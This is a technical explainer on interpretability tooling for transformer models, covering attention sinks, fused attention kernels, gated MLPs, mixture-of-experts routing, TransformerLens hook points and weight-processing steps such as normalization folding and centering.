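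In an ordinary model, adding 3 to all of a query's scores has no effect, so researchers can ignore anything that contributes equally to every key. In the example with a sink, adding 3 would raise the total attention on real tokens from 0.58 to 0.96, so these contributions matter. The sink may therefore do more than absorb unused attention, a possibility that gokamoda (2026) also raises.

Hugging Face's *GptOss* calls the sinks "learnable auxiliary tokens", although each is just a number, while NVIDIA's *GPT OSS* page refers to a "learnable softmax". Hugging Face stores the sinks in a tensor named `sinks` in each attention layer. The 20-billion-parameter model has one for each of the 64 query heads in each of its 24 layers, or 1,536 in total.

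Hugging Face's code appends the sink to each row of scores, applies the softmax and then drops the extra column. The attention patterns therefore have the usual shape, and a researcher can recover the sink's share from what is missing:

```python
sink_weight = 1 - pattern.sum(dim=-1)
```

Scripts that rescale each row to sum to one would hide the sink. If a researcher then put the rescaled pattern back into the model, the head's output would be too strong.

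HookedTransformerConfig has no setting for a sink, and HookedTransformer's softmax covers only real tokens. TransformerLens's `maintain_native_attention` option for TransformerBridge leaves the whole attention computation to Hugging Face's code. This gives the right output, but the bridge can't insert hook points between the steps of that computation.

### Fused attention and eager attention

Hugging Face offers several implementations of attention for the same model. The simplest, called "eager", computes all the scores, applies the softmax and multiplies the resulting pattern by the values in separate steps. Faster implementations combine these steps into one GPU program, called a fused kernel. Hugging Face uses PyTorch's version, "sdpa", by default for most models.

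For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, one layer of Llama 3 8B has 32 × 8,192² attention scores, which take up 4 GiB at two bytes each, and its attention pattern takes up another 4 GiB. A fused kernel avoids storing either in full by working through the keys in small blocks. For each query, it keeps a running total of the exponentiated scores and another of the values weighted by them, and it discards each block's scores before loading the next block. At the end, it divides the weighted total by the total of the exponentiated scores. The full scores and attention pattern are never in memory, so a hook point can't read or replace them.

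This also makes gpt-oss awkward to run with fused kernels. According to Hugging Face, the model doesn't support sdpa because applying the sink requires access to the scores before the softmax. PyTorch's Flex Attention can run the model because it also returns ℓ_i, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores for each query. Hugging Face's code then uses ℓ_i to correct the result for the sink.

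TransformerBridge therefore loads models with eager attention, which makes Hugging Face's code return the attention pattern. But the code returns the pattern too late to change it, and doesn't return the pre-softmax scores at all.

To fill both hook points properly, the bridge has to compute attention itself. TransformerLens reimplements the computation step by step for models with rotary embeddings, including softcapping and sliding windows, and for GPT-2-style models with a joint query-key-value matrix. So although TransformerBridge wraps the original model, its attention can go wrong in some of the same ways as HookedTransformer's. According to TransformerLens, the bridge can't access settings such as the cap, the window and the list of layer types unless someone explicitly copies them from Hugging Face's configuration.

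Eager and fused attention are mathematically equivalent but round differently. According to TransformerLens, the bridge and Hugging Face's model typically differ by less than 0.00005 in 32-bit precision when both use eager attention, and by less than 0.0005 when either uses sdpa. Loading Hugging Face's model with `attn_implementation="eager"` for the comparison avoids extra rounding differences that could hide a small error in the bridge.

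## Gated MLPs and mixture-of-experts layers

The feed-forward layer usually holds most of a block's weights. In Llama 3 8B, it has 176 million weights per block, compared with 42 million for attention. GPT-2's feed-forward layer has two matrices, but Llama, Gemma, Qwen and most other recent models use three. In mixture-of-experts models, each block has many separate feed-forward networks, sometimes hundreds.

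### The gate

Leaving out biases, the plain and gated layers are

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{plain}}(x) = \text{act}(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{gated}}(x) = \big(\text{act}(x W_{\text{gate}}) \odot x W_{\text{in}}\big)\, W_{\text{out}}$$

where x is the token's normalized vector. The gated layer computes two vectors of width d_mlp from x, applies the activation function to only one of them, and multiplies the two entry by entry. Llama's activation function is SiLU, which is z/(1 + e^(−z)). It is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. Papers call a gated layer with SiLU "SwiGLU" and one with GELU, as in Gemma, "GeGLU".

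The names map as follows. The shapes are for Llama 3 8B, in the orientation that TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documents:

| Hugging Face | Canonical component | Canonical weight | Hook point |
|---|---|---|---|
| gate_proj | mlp.gate | W_gate, [4096, 14336] | `hook_pre` (its output) |
| up_proj | mlp.in | W_in, [4096, 14336] | `hook_pre_linear` (its output) |
| down_proj | mlp.out | W_out, [14336, 4096] | `hook_post` (its input) |

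`hook_pre` means "before the activation function" in both GPT-2 and Llama, but W_in has a different role in each model. In GPT-2, W_in feeds the activation function, so `hook_pre` holds xW_in. In Llama, W_gate feeds the activation function and W_in produces the linear term, so `hook_pre` holds xW_gate. A script that compares `hook_pre` with xW_in will therefore work on GPT-2 and fail on Llama.

### What counts as a neuron's activation

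Interpretability researchers call each of the d_mlp hidden units a neuron. For one token, a neuron in Llama might have any of these values:

| Gate (`hook_pre`) | SiLU of the gate | Linear term (`hook_pre_linear`) | Product (`hook_post`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −1.5 | −2.64 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.07 | 1.5 | −0.11 |
| −4 | −0.07 | −10 | 0.72 |

The layer multiplies the product by the neuron's row of W_out and adds the result to its output.

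In GPT-2, a neuron's activation is the GELU of its input. The activation never falls below about −0.17, so an active neuron is one with a large positive value. In Llama, "the neuron's activation" could mean the SiLU of the gate or the product. The first three rows of the table have the same gate value, but the neuron writes in one direction in the first row, in the opposite direction in the second, and not at all in the third. Researchers often study a neuron by collecting the texts on which its activation is highest. If they do this with `hook_post`, they miss the texts where the product is strongly negative, although the neuron affects the output just as much there.

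The sign of the product in `hook_post` has no meaning by itself, because multiplying a neuron's column of W_in and its row of W_out by −1 reverses the sign without changing the model's output. Multiplying the column by 10 and dividing the row by 10 also leaves the output unchanged, but makes `hook_post` ten times larger. To compare how much two neurons write, a researcher should therefore multiply each product by the length of the neuron's row of W_out. In GPT-2, these changes to the weights would alter the output, because the GELU of −z isn't minus the GELU of z.

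Setting any one of the three hook points to zero switches the neuron off, but the effect of a smaller change depends on which one is changed. In the first row of the table, halving the linear term halves the product to 1.32, while halving the gate reduces it to 1.10 because SiLU is nonlinear.

The multiplication also makes it harder to trace a neuron's activation back to earlier layers. Suppose one attention head supplies the whole linear term of 1.5 and an earlier feed-forward layer supplies the whole gate value of 2. Removing either one reduces the product to zero, so each seems responsible for all 2.64. Researchers can hold the gate fixed, which makes the product linear in x and easy to divide among earlier layers, but in this example that would attribute the whole activation to the attention head and none of it to the feed-forward layer.

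### Different hooks for the same formula

HookedTransformer computes the gated layer itself, so all three inner hook points work. In TransformerBridge, whether they work depends on which class wraps the layer. Llama's adapter uses GatedMLPBridge. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_mlp module*, this class's inner hook points fire only when the weights are processed and the bridge is in compatibility mode, in which it imitates HookedTransformer. Otherwise, the bridge calls Hugging Face's layer as a whole, and only the hook points at the layer's input and output fire.

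Qwen2 and Qwen3 use the same formula as Llama, but TransformerLens wraps their dense feed-forward layers in a different class, `MLPBridge`. The alias table in the `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.mlp` module points `hook_pre` to the output of `mlp.in`, which is `up_proj` in these models. So `hook_pre` is the gate in Llama and the linear term in Qwen. The two tensors have the same shape, and `MLPBridge` has no `hook_pre_linear` alias. The longer names `mlp.gate.hook_out` and `mlp.in.hook_out` refer to the same quantities in both classes, so they are safer for code that must run on both model families.

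TransformerBridge has a separate class, JointGateUpMLPBridge, for models such as GLM that store gate_proj and up_proj as one fused matrix. candle-mi, an interpretability library written in Rust, also distinguishes plain, gated and fused layers. Splitting the fused matrix is simpler than splitting GPT-2's attention matrix, because there are only two parts and no heads. But the parts have the same shape, so a converter can easily swap them by mistake.

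With the values in the first row of the table, swapping them gives SiLU(1.5) × 2 = 2.45 instead of 2.64, which might be mistaken for a rounding error. In the second row, swapping them gives −0.55 instead of −2.64.

OpenAI's gpt-oss alternates between gate and linear columns instead of storing them in two halves. It also uses a different formula:

$$h = g \cdot \sigma(1.702\, g) \cdot (u + 1)$$

Here g is the gate, u is the linear term and σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The model limits g to at most 7 and u to between −7 and 7 before applying the formula. For g = 2 and u = −1.5, the result is −0.97, while Llama's formula gives −2.64. A converter could add the 1 to the linear term's bias, much as it does with Gemma's normalization weights. Changing the weights cannot reproduce the two limits, and HookedTransformerConfig has no setting for them.

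### How a router chooses experts

Mixtral 8x7B has eight feed-forward networks, called experts, in every block and uses two of them for each token. Each expert is a gated MLP with its own three matrices. OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128.

For each token, the layer works as follows:

1. A small matrix called the router multiplies the token's vector x and produces one logit per expert.
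2. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities.
3. The layer selects the k experts with the highest probabilities.
4. In some models, it divides these k probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one. This is renormalization.
5. It runs only the selected experts and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

If g_i is the weight of expert E_i, the output is

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

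Suppose a layer has four experts with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The softmax gives 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, so the layer selects the first two experts. Their weights stay at 0.644 and 0.237, which add up to 0.881, unless the layer renormalizes them to 0.731 and 0.269.

The setting `norm_topk_prob` determines whether the layer renormalizes the selected experts' weights. It is off by default in HookedTransformerConfig. Mixtral always renormalizes, Qwen3-30B-A3B has the setting on, and OLMoE has it off. The wrong value gives an output with the right direction but the wrong length. The error is 12% in the example, but it can be much larger. If OLMoE's router gave its 64 experts nearly equal weights, the eight selected experts' weights would sum to about 1/8, and renormalizing would make the output about eight times too large.

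Some code selects the experts first and applies the softmax only to their logits. This gives the renormalized weights directly, since e²/(e² + e¹) is also 0.731. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.moe.layers* has a separate setting for each choice, `softmax_before_topk` and `norm_topk_prob`, so someone translating a configuration has to read them together.

NVIDIA's list also includes a choice of scoring function, a scaling factor for the weights and a limit on how many groups of experts a token may use. DeepSeek-V3 needs all three. It applies a sigmoid to each logit separately instead of a softmax. With the logits above and renormalization, the weights would be 0.546 and 0.454, much closer together than with the softmax. To spread the work more evenly, DeepSeek-V3 also adds a correction to each expert's score when it selects experts, but not when it calculates the weights. The expert ranked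 highest in the selection therefore doesn't always get the largest weight.

**Shared experts.** Some models, including DeepSeek-V3, also have experts that process every token, whatever the router selects:

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i\, E_i(x) + E_{\text{shared}}(x)$$

A shared expert works like an ordinary dense feed-forward layer that runs alongside the routed experts. Some models multiply its output by a separate gate. HookedTransformerConfig has no setting for shared experts or sigmoid router scores, so it can't describe DeepSeek-V3's feed-forward layers.

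The name "gate" has two meanings. Hugging Face uses `gate` for the router in its code for many mixture-of-experts models, and NVIDIA does the same in its own code. In the canonical form, `mlp.gate` is the matrix W_gate inside a gated MLP. An expert layer has both a single router and a W_gate for every expert.

Expert selection is all-or-nothing. If two experts have logits of 1.001 and 1.000 and only one can be selected, a tiny change in x can replace one expert's output with the other's. This complicates activation patching. If a researcher patches an attention head's output in block 3 and the prediction changes, the cause could be the information the head moved or a different choice of experts in block 4. Gradients don't help separate these causes, because they describe changes small enough that the same experts stay selected.

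One solution is to record the router's choices in the original run and force the same choices in the patched run. Hugging Face's *[Doc] MoE routing capture and replay recipe* explains how to do this by replacing the router with a modified version, without changing the rest of the model's code.

### The size of Mixtral's expert layers

HookedTransformerConfig calculates the number of feed-forward weights in a block as

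$$(d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{mlp}} \times 3 + d_{\text{model}}) \times n_{\text{experts}}$$

The factor of 3 is for the three matrices of a gated MLP and would be 2 for a plain one. The added d_model is one expert's column in the router. Mixtral has a d_model of 4,096, a d_mlp of 14,336 and eight experts:

$$(4{,}096 \times 14{,}336 \times 3 + 4{,}096) \times 8 \approx 1.409 \text{ billion}$$

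Over 32 blocks, this comes to about 45.1 billion weights. The routers account for only about one million of them.

Mixtral 8x7B has about 46.7 billion parameters in total, rather than the 56 billion its name implies, because the experts share the attention layers and embeddings. Its attention layers have the same dimensions as Llama 3 8B's, so `n_params` overstates their parameter count by the same 800 million. The error matters less here because it is under 2% of the total.

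For each token, Mixtral uses only two experts per block, or about 11.3 billion expert weights in total. Attention and embeddings bring the number of active parameters to about 13 billion. This number largely determines how fast the model generates text. Hugging Face's *Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers* (2026) illustrates this with the smaller gpt-oss model, which has 21 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active. If each parameter takes two bytes, the computer reads 7.2 GB of weights per token. A Mac that reads about 800 GB per second should produce about 111 tokens per second, and Hugging Face measured about 115.

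Memory use depends on the total parameter count, because the router may send the next token to any expert. HookedTransformer uses four bytes per weight by default, so Mixtral's expert layers alone would take about 180 GB. Researchers comparing models by size also have to decide which count to use. `n_params` includes every expert, so ranking by it puts Mixtral next to dense models that do more than three times as much computation per token.

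### Separate experts or one wrapped layer

HookedTransformer builds every expert as a separate module with its own hook points, such as those in `blocks.5.mlp.experts.3`, so a researcher can read or change a single neuron in a single expert. An expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it, so its activations have one row for each of those tokens rather than one for each position in the prompt. The router's weights and its choices of experts also have hook points, and the researcher needs those choices to tell which token each row belongs to.

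TransformerBridge wraps the whole mixture-of-experts layer in a class called MoEBridge. It has hook points for the layer's input, its output and the router's scores, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.moe module*. The scores are available only if Hugging Face's code for the model returns them with the output. That code also determines whether the scores are logits or finished weights, so it helps to check whether they are all positive and what they add up to.

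MoEBridge keeps the names `hook_pre` and `hook_post`, but makes them aliases for the layer's input and output:

| | Llama 3 8B (GatedMLPBridge) | Qwen3, dense (MLPBridge) | OLMoE (MoEBridge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hook_pre` | Gate, before SiLU | Linear term | Input of the whole layer |
| `hook_post` | Product for each neuron | Product for each neuron | Output of the whole layer |
| Width | d_mlp | d_mlp | d_model |

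Old scripts therefore run on OLMoE, but they act on coordinates of the layer's output instead of neurons. For example, a script might switch off neuron 500 by setting entry 500 of `hook_post` to zero. In Llama, this removes one neuron's contribution. In OLMoE, it removes coordinate 500 of everything the eight active experts write to the residual stream. Similarly, a script that measures how many neurons are active for each token would count output coordinates in OLMoE. Users can detect this difference by checking the width of `hook_post`, which has 2,048 entries in OLMoE, equal to its d_model, while each expert has 1,024 neurons.

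Some MoE models don't fit even when the layer is wrapped whole, because they use experts in some blocks and an ordinary dense feed-forward layer in others. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_moe` module supports only models with experts in every block, because MoEBridge can't handle Qwen's dense layers.

### Packed experts in Transformers 5

MoEBridge can't simply add hook points to each expert, because in version 5 of Transformers the experts are no longer separate modules. The published files still store their weights separately. DeepSeek-V3's files, for example, have a gate_proj for each of the 256 experts in a block. But GPUs run fastest when one operation handles all the experts, which requires their weights to be in one tensor, so Hugging Face joins the weights while loading the model.

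Mixtral's files call the three matrices w1, w2 and w3. The Hugging Face loader joins each expert's w1 (gate) and w3 (linear term) and stacks the results from all eight experts into a tensor called `gate_up_proj`. It stacks the w2 matrices into another tensor, `down_proj`. TransformerLens also converts weights like this, but Hugging Face does it for speed and produces a different layout. A conversion function written to read w1 from each expert of the loaded model has to slice `gate_up_proj` instead.

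TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmoe module* gives the layout of these tensors for OLMoE. With that model's dimensions, they are:

| Tensor | Layout | Shape in OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| `gate_up_proj` | [num_experts, 2 × d_mlp, d_model] | [64, 2048, 2048] |
| `down_proj` | [num_experts, d_model, d_mlp] | [64, 2048, 1024] |

Each expert's part of `gate_up_proj` happens to be square, so the shape doesn't reveal whether a converter has transposed it.

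Although an expert's slice has no hook point, a researcher can calculate its neurons from the layer's input. For expert 3 in block 5 of OLMoE:

```python
x = cache["blocks.5.mlp.hook_in"][0]                     # [position, 2048]
experts = hf_model.model.layers[5].mlp.experts
W_gate, W_up = experts.gate_up_proj[3].chunk(2, dim=0)   # two of [1024, 2048]
h = F.silu(x @ W_gate.T) * (x @ W_up.T)                  # [position, 1024]
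```

Here `hf_model` is the Hugging Face model and `F` is PyTorch's `torch.nn.functional`. The result has a row for every token, but the researcher has to discard the rows for tokens that the router sent to other experts, because the model never performed those computations.

Changing a neuron is also possible without a hook point inside the expert, because everything after h is linear. If the researcher wants to change h by Δh for a token with router weight g, they can add

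$$\Delta y = g\, \Delta h\, W_{\text{out}}$$

to the layer's output, where W_out is the transpose of the expert's slice of `down_proj`. For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.6 and the expert has a weight of 0.3. To switch the neuron off, the researcher subtracts 0.78 times its row of W_out.

Another option is to change how the model runs its experts. Hugging Face's *Experts backends* describes several interchangeable methods:

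| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| `eager` | Runs the selected experts one after another, each on its own tokens |
| `batched_mm` | Copies the selected experts' weights for every token and multiplies them all at once |
| `grouped_mm` | Sorts the tokens by expert, then multiplies each group by its expert's weights in one operation |
| `sonicmoe` | Combines the routing, the gated layer and the output projection in fused GPU programs |

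The first three methods calculate the hidden vectors as ordinary tensors, though in different orders. As with fused attention, hook points can't reach the steps inside the fused programs. Researchers can register their own method through the same interface, such as a version of `eager` that passes each hidden vector through a hook point.

A researcher who modifies only the `grouped_mm` function would have to make sure that the model always uses it. A model set to `grouped_mm` on a GPU processes the prompt with that function but switches to `batched_mm` when it generates new tokens, so the change would no longer apply during generation.

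### An experiment that needs access to each expert

Neurons in dense models often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested whether neurons inside experts are more specific. They compared 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, code elements and LaTeX features. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept.

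They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize the concept from between 1 and 64 neurons. They used the product of the gate and the linear term as each neuron's activation. They trained a probe for every layer of the dense models and every expert in the MoE models, and kept the best result. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true examples it finds, and is 1 for a perfect probe.

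Single-neuron probes often came close to the best possible score in MoE models but did much worse in dense models. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters, also scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same total size. MoE models that use a smaller share of their experts scored higher, and Mixtral, which uses a quarter, scored lowest.

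However, the design gives the MoE models some advantages. For each concept and number of neurons, the OLMoE result is the best of 1,024 probes (64 experts in each of 16 layers), while the result for the dense OLMo-1B is the best of 16, so OLMoE's will tend to be higher by chance alone. OLMoE also has about three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B, despite having a similar number of parameters.

In addition, each expert's probe received only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the router may already have done much of the sorting. If 90% of an expert's tokens are examples of the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 0.95. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter and deliberately measure what the expert represents after that filtering. Their result is good evidence that a router and an expert together isolate concepts well,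 but weaker evidence about the neurons themselves.

The second part of the study treats a whole expert as the unit to interpret. Herbst and colleagues looked for the texts on which each expert had the most effect. The router's weight isn't enough for this, because an expert can have a high weight and still write almost nothing. They therefore ranked tokens by the length of the vector that the expert adds to the residual stream:

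$$g_i(x)\, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$$

This requires each expert's output separately, and the output hook of MoEBridge gives only their sum.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read 20 of these texts for each expert, along with the words that the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description. It then used the description to distinguish 10 new texts on which the expert was active from 10 on which other experts were active. Its F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX formulas. The descriptions were sometimes too narrow. The model described one expert in an early layer as handling the endings of names and technical terms, but that expert responded to whatever followed certain prefixes, such as "up" and "off".

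Herbst and colleagues tested whether the descriptions predict an expert's effect by writing 20 new prompts for each of 30 OLMoE experts, based only on that expert's description. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should be active at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. They multiplied the output of each expert in the layer by the unembedding vector for the target word, holding the final normalization fixed, and ranked the experts by the result.

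On most of the matching prompts, the expert ranked first or at least among the top eight. OLMoE runs eight experts for each token, so ranking among the top eight means little more than that the router selected the expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. This is weak evidence, because a router choosing eight of 64 experts at random would leave out any particular expert 87.5% of the time. The router's consistent selection of the expert on prompts written from its description is more convincing, because it would be very unlikely by chance.

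## Parallel blocks, extra normalizations and weight processing

In a GPT-2 block, the attention layer writes to the residual stream before the feed-forward layer reads from it. GPT-J, Pythia and several other models give both layers the same input instead:

$$x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x_{\text{pre}})) + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}_2(x_{\text{pre}}))$$

This arrangement is called a parallel block. It lets the hardware compute both layers at once, but it gives a different result from GPT-2's order. Suppose there is no normalization, the residual stream is the number 1, the attention layer adds 2, and the feed-forward layer outputs twice its input. In GPT-2's order, x_mid is 3, the feed-forward layer adds 6, and the block ends at 9. In a parallel block, the feed-forward layer reads the original 1, so it adds only 2 and the block ends at 5.

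### Why a parallel block has no hook_resid_mid

A researcher can still add the attention output to x_pre, but no layer in a parallel block takes that sum as input, so there is no intermediate activation to patch. HookedTransformer therefore omits `hook_resid_mid` when `parallel_attn_mlp` is on. TransformerBridge uses a separate class, ParallelBlockBridge, which also lacks that hook. TransformerLens lists GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Phi, Cohere, CodeGen and some Falcon models as needing this class.

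The ordinary block class would return the wrong tensor for `hook_resid_mid` in Pythia, because it places that hook at the input of the second normalization, which in Pythia is x_pre. The tensor would have the right shape, but patching it would change only the feed-forward layer's input, not the tensor to which the block adds its outputs.

Scripts that step through the residual stream twice per block, for example to plot how a prediction develops, have to take one step per block in models with parallel blocks. The possible paths through the model also change. In GPT-2, a head in block 5 can influence the feed-forward layer in the same block, but in Pythia the first feed-forward layer it can reach is in block 6. Removing the head in Pythia therefore cannot change the output of block 5's feed-forward layer, so an unchanged output is not evidence that the layer learned to ignore the head. The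 longest path through Pythia-160M has 12 layers, compared with 24 in GPT-2 small, although both models have 12 blocks.

Parallel models differ in how many normalizations they have. GPT-J normalizes x_pre once and passes the result to both the attention and feed-forward layers, while Pythia has two normalizations with separate weights. TransformerLens describes `parallel_attn_mlp` as having the feed-forward layer read `ln1`, which is correct for GPT-J but not for Pythia. HookedTransformer's blocks have both `ln1` and `ln2`, so its converter for GPT-J copies the shared weights into both. Copying one set of Pythia's weights into both would give every feed-forward layer the wrong input, even though the shapes would match.

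### Normalizing a layer's output

Gemma 2 normalizes each layer's input, as GPT-2 does, and then normalizes its output before adding it to the residual stream:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Norm}_{1,\text{post}}\big(\text{Attn}(\text{Norm}_1(x_{\text{pre}}))\big)$$

The feed-forward layer has the same two steps, so each block has four normalizations. Hugging Face uses the name `post_attention_layernorm` for different normalizations in Llama and Gemma 2. In Llama, it is the normalization before the feed-forward layer, which is `ln2` in the canonical form. In Gemma 2, it is the normalization of the attention output, or `ln1_post`, and `ln2` is `pre_feedforward_layernorm`. If Llama's mapping were used for Gemma 2, `hook_resid_mid` would capture the raw attention output instead of the residual stream.

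Researchers use `hook_attn_out` to find out what the attention layer added to the residual stream. In Gemma 2, it therefore has to come after the output normalization. TransformerBridge by default makes `hook_attn_out` an alias for `attn.hook_out`, the output of the attention module itself, which is too early here. An adapter can redirect it:

```python
hook_alias_overrides = {"hook_attn_out": "ln1_post.hook_out"}
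```

With this override, x_pre plus `hook_attn_out` gives x_mid again. `hook_mlp_out` needs the same change. `attn.hook_out` still gives the vector before normalization, so in Gemma 2 it differs from `hook_attn_out`.

The output normalization also makes each head's contribution depend on the other heads in the layer. Suppose a layer has two heads that write (3, 0) and (0, 4), and all the normalization weights are 1. The sum is (3, 4), which RMSNorm turns into (0.85, 1.13). Without the second head, the sum is (3, 0) and the normalized output is (1.41, 0), so the first head's contribution grows by two thirds even though its own output is unchanged. In GPT-2, which doesn't normalize the attention output, the contribution would be 3 in both cases.

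OLMo 2 normalizes the outputs of its attention and feed-forward layers, but not the residual stream they read from. This matters for the weight processing described below.

### Folding the normalization into the next matrix

After converting a model's weights, HookedTransformer by default rewrites them to make the model easier to analyze. Each step relies on a mathematical property of GPT-2, and newer models lack some of these properties.

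The first step concerns the learned scale γ and shift β in layer normalization. Write n for the vector after the mean has gone and the length is standard, but before γ and β. The next matrix W, with bias b, then gives

$$(\gamma \odot n + \beta)\,W + b \;=\; n\,\underbrace{\text{diag}(\gamma)\,W}_{W_{\text{eff}}} \;+\; \underbrace{\beta W + b}_{b_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal, so W_eff is W with each row multiplied by the matching entry of γ. The library stores W_eff and b_eff, drops γ and β, and calls the remaining step LayerNormPre.

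For a two-dimensional example, take x = (5, 1). Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2, so n = (1, −1). Let γ = (2, 3), β = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{eff}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 9 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_{\text{eff}} = (1, 2) + (0, 1) = (1, 3)$$

| | Vector entering the matrix | After the matrix | After the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
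| Original | (3, −3) | (−6, 3) | (−6, 4) |
| Folded | (1, −1) | (−7, 1) | (−6, 4) |

Folding only requires a linear layer directly after the normalization. TransformerLens' *Further Comments* argues that it never makes sense to treat γ and W as separate objects, because the model uses only their product. In models without attention biases, such as GPT-Neo, the library has to create biases to hold βW.

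The entries of n always add up to zero, so adding the same number to every entry in a column of W_eff doesn't change the product of n and W_eff. The library uses this to subtract each column's mean. In the example, the means are 5.5 and 3.5, and the rows become (−3.5, 0.5) and (3.5, −0.5). Multiplying (1, −1) by this matrix still gives (−7, 1).

Llama, Gemma and Qwen use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. The scale folds in as before, and there is usually no β to fold, but subtracting the column means now changes the output. For x = (5, 1), RMSNorm gives (1.39, 0.28) before γ. W_eff maps this to (5.27, 6.38), while the version with centered columns maps it to (−3.88, 0.55). The documentation in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* therefore says to switch off both bias folding and this centering for RMSNorm.

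Gemma 2's input normalizations fold in the usual way, but its output normalizations write straight to the residual stream, so there is no next matrix to absorb γ. Folding γ back into W_O doesn't work either, because W_O comes before the normalization and scaling its output changes the value the normalization divides by. For example, with an attention output of (3, 4) and γ = (2, 1), the correct result is (1.70, 1.13), but scaling first gives (6, 4), which normalizes to (1.18, 0.78). HookedTransformer leaves the output normalization weights in place and replaces only `ln1`, `ln2` and the final normalization.

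A converter has to add the 1 to Gemma's normalization weights before folding them, because no separate normalization weights remain afterward. TransformerBridge handles architecture-specific changes in `preprocess_weights`, a function that runs before the standard processing. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* (2026) gives Gemma's embedding scale as an example.

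### Centering what the model writes

In GPT-2, every layer that reads the residual stream first subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to all 768 entries never affects a prediction. The model has 767 usable dimensions, and the library can remove the unused one by centering everything that writes to the stream. It subtracts the mean from each row of the embedding, the position embedding, W_O and W_out, and from the output biases.

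If an attention layer writes (5, 1) before centering, it writes (2, −2) afterward. Layer normalization turns both into (1, −1), so the next layer gets the same input. RMSNorm turns (5, 1) into (1.39, 0.28) and (2, −2) into (1, −1), so centering would change a Llama model's predictions. It would also change the predictions of Nanda's small models with `final_rms`, because their last normalization doesn't subtract the mean, and of OLMo 2, whose layers read the residual stream without normalizing it.

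After centering, the residual stream in GPT-2 has a mean of zero, so subtracting the mean in layer normalization changes nothing. The variance then equals the mean square, and layer normalization gives the same result as RMSNorm. Any model like GPT-2 can therefore be converted to an RMSNorm model, but a Llama model can't generally be converted to one that uses layer normalization.

It isn't obvious how much this step helps. The TransformerLens notes explain why removing the dimension is safe, but their writer admits to having no idea why it would be useful. One modest benefit is that the size of a layer's output no longer includes a part that the rest of the model ignores.

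### Centering the unembedding

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the library subtracts from each residual stream dimension's unembedding weights their average over the vocabulary. In a three-token vocabulary, this changes logits of 3, 1 and 2 to 1, −1 and 0.

Centering is useful when a researcher wants to know what a component contributed to one token's logit. A component that raises every logit by 5 has no effect on the prediction, but without centering it would seem to support whichever token the researcher was looking at.

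Because Gemma 2 caps its output logits, centering them before the cap can change the token probabilities, even though it lowers every logit by the same amount. Suppose two tokens have logits of 25 and 20. Without centering, the first token is about 20 times as likely as the second after the cap. If centering lowers both logits by 20, the cap hardly affects them, and the first token is about 140 times as likely.

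### Folding value biases

Each value vector in GPT-2 includes a bias b_V, which is the same for every token. The head averages the values with attention weights that sum to one, so the bias comes through unchanged, wherever the head attends:

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(u_j W_V + b_V) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, u_j W_V \;+\; b_V$$

After multiplication by W_O, it is just a constant that the head adds at every position. The library moves these constants from all the heads into the layer's output bias and sets the value biases to zero:

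$$b_O' = b_O + \sum_h b_V^h W_O^h$$

Once the value biases are folded into the attention output bias, a head's output contains only the information it moved from other tokens or its own. This step has to come after the normalization folding, because folding the normalization bias β into W_V creates new value biases. In a model with shared value heads, each shared bias is added once for every query head that uses it.

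In gpt-oss, the attention sink breaks this rule. If the weights on real tokens add up to 0.58, the head passes on only 0.58 b_V. Folding would add the full b_V W_O to the output, and the error would vary from token to token, so no other constant could correct it. The model has value biases, so this problem arises in practice.

An additional step, off by default, replaces a head's matrices with others that have the same products W_Q W_K^T and W_V W_O. The new W_O only rotates its input, so z has the same norm as the head's output. Replacing W_Q and W_K works only if nothing comes between them in the score calculation. Rotary embeddings apply a rotation there, so the new matrices would give the right scores only when the query and key are at the same position.

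### Which cases the loader catches

The loading code in the May 2026 version of HookedTransformer switches off some of these steps when they don't apply, and logs a warning. TransformerLens handles the cases as follows:

| Case | What the loader does |
|---|---|
| Cap on the output logits | Skips centering of the unembedding |
| OLMo 2 | Skips folding of the normalization and centering of what the model writes |
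| Mixture-of-experts | Skips folding of the normalization |
| Shortformer | Skips folding and both kinds of centering |
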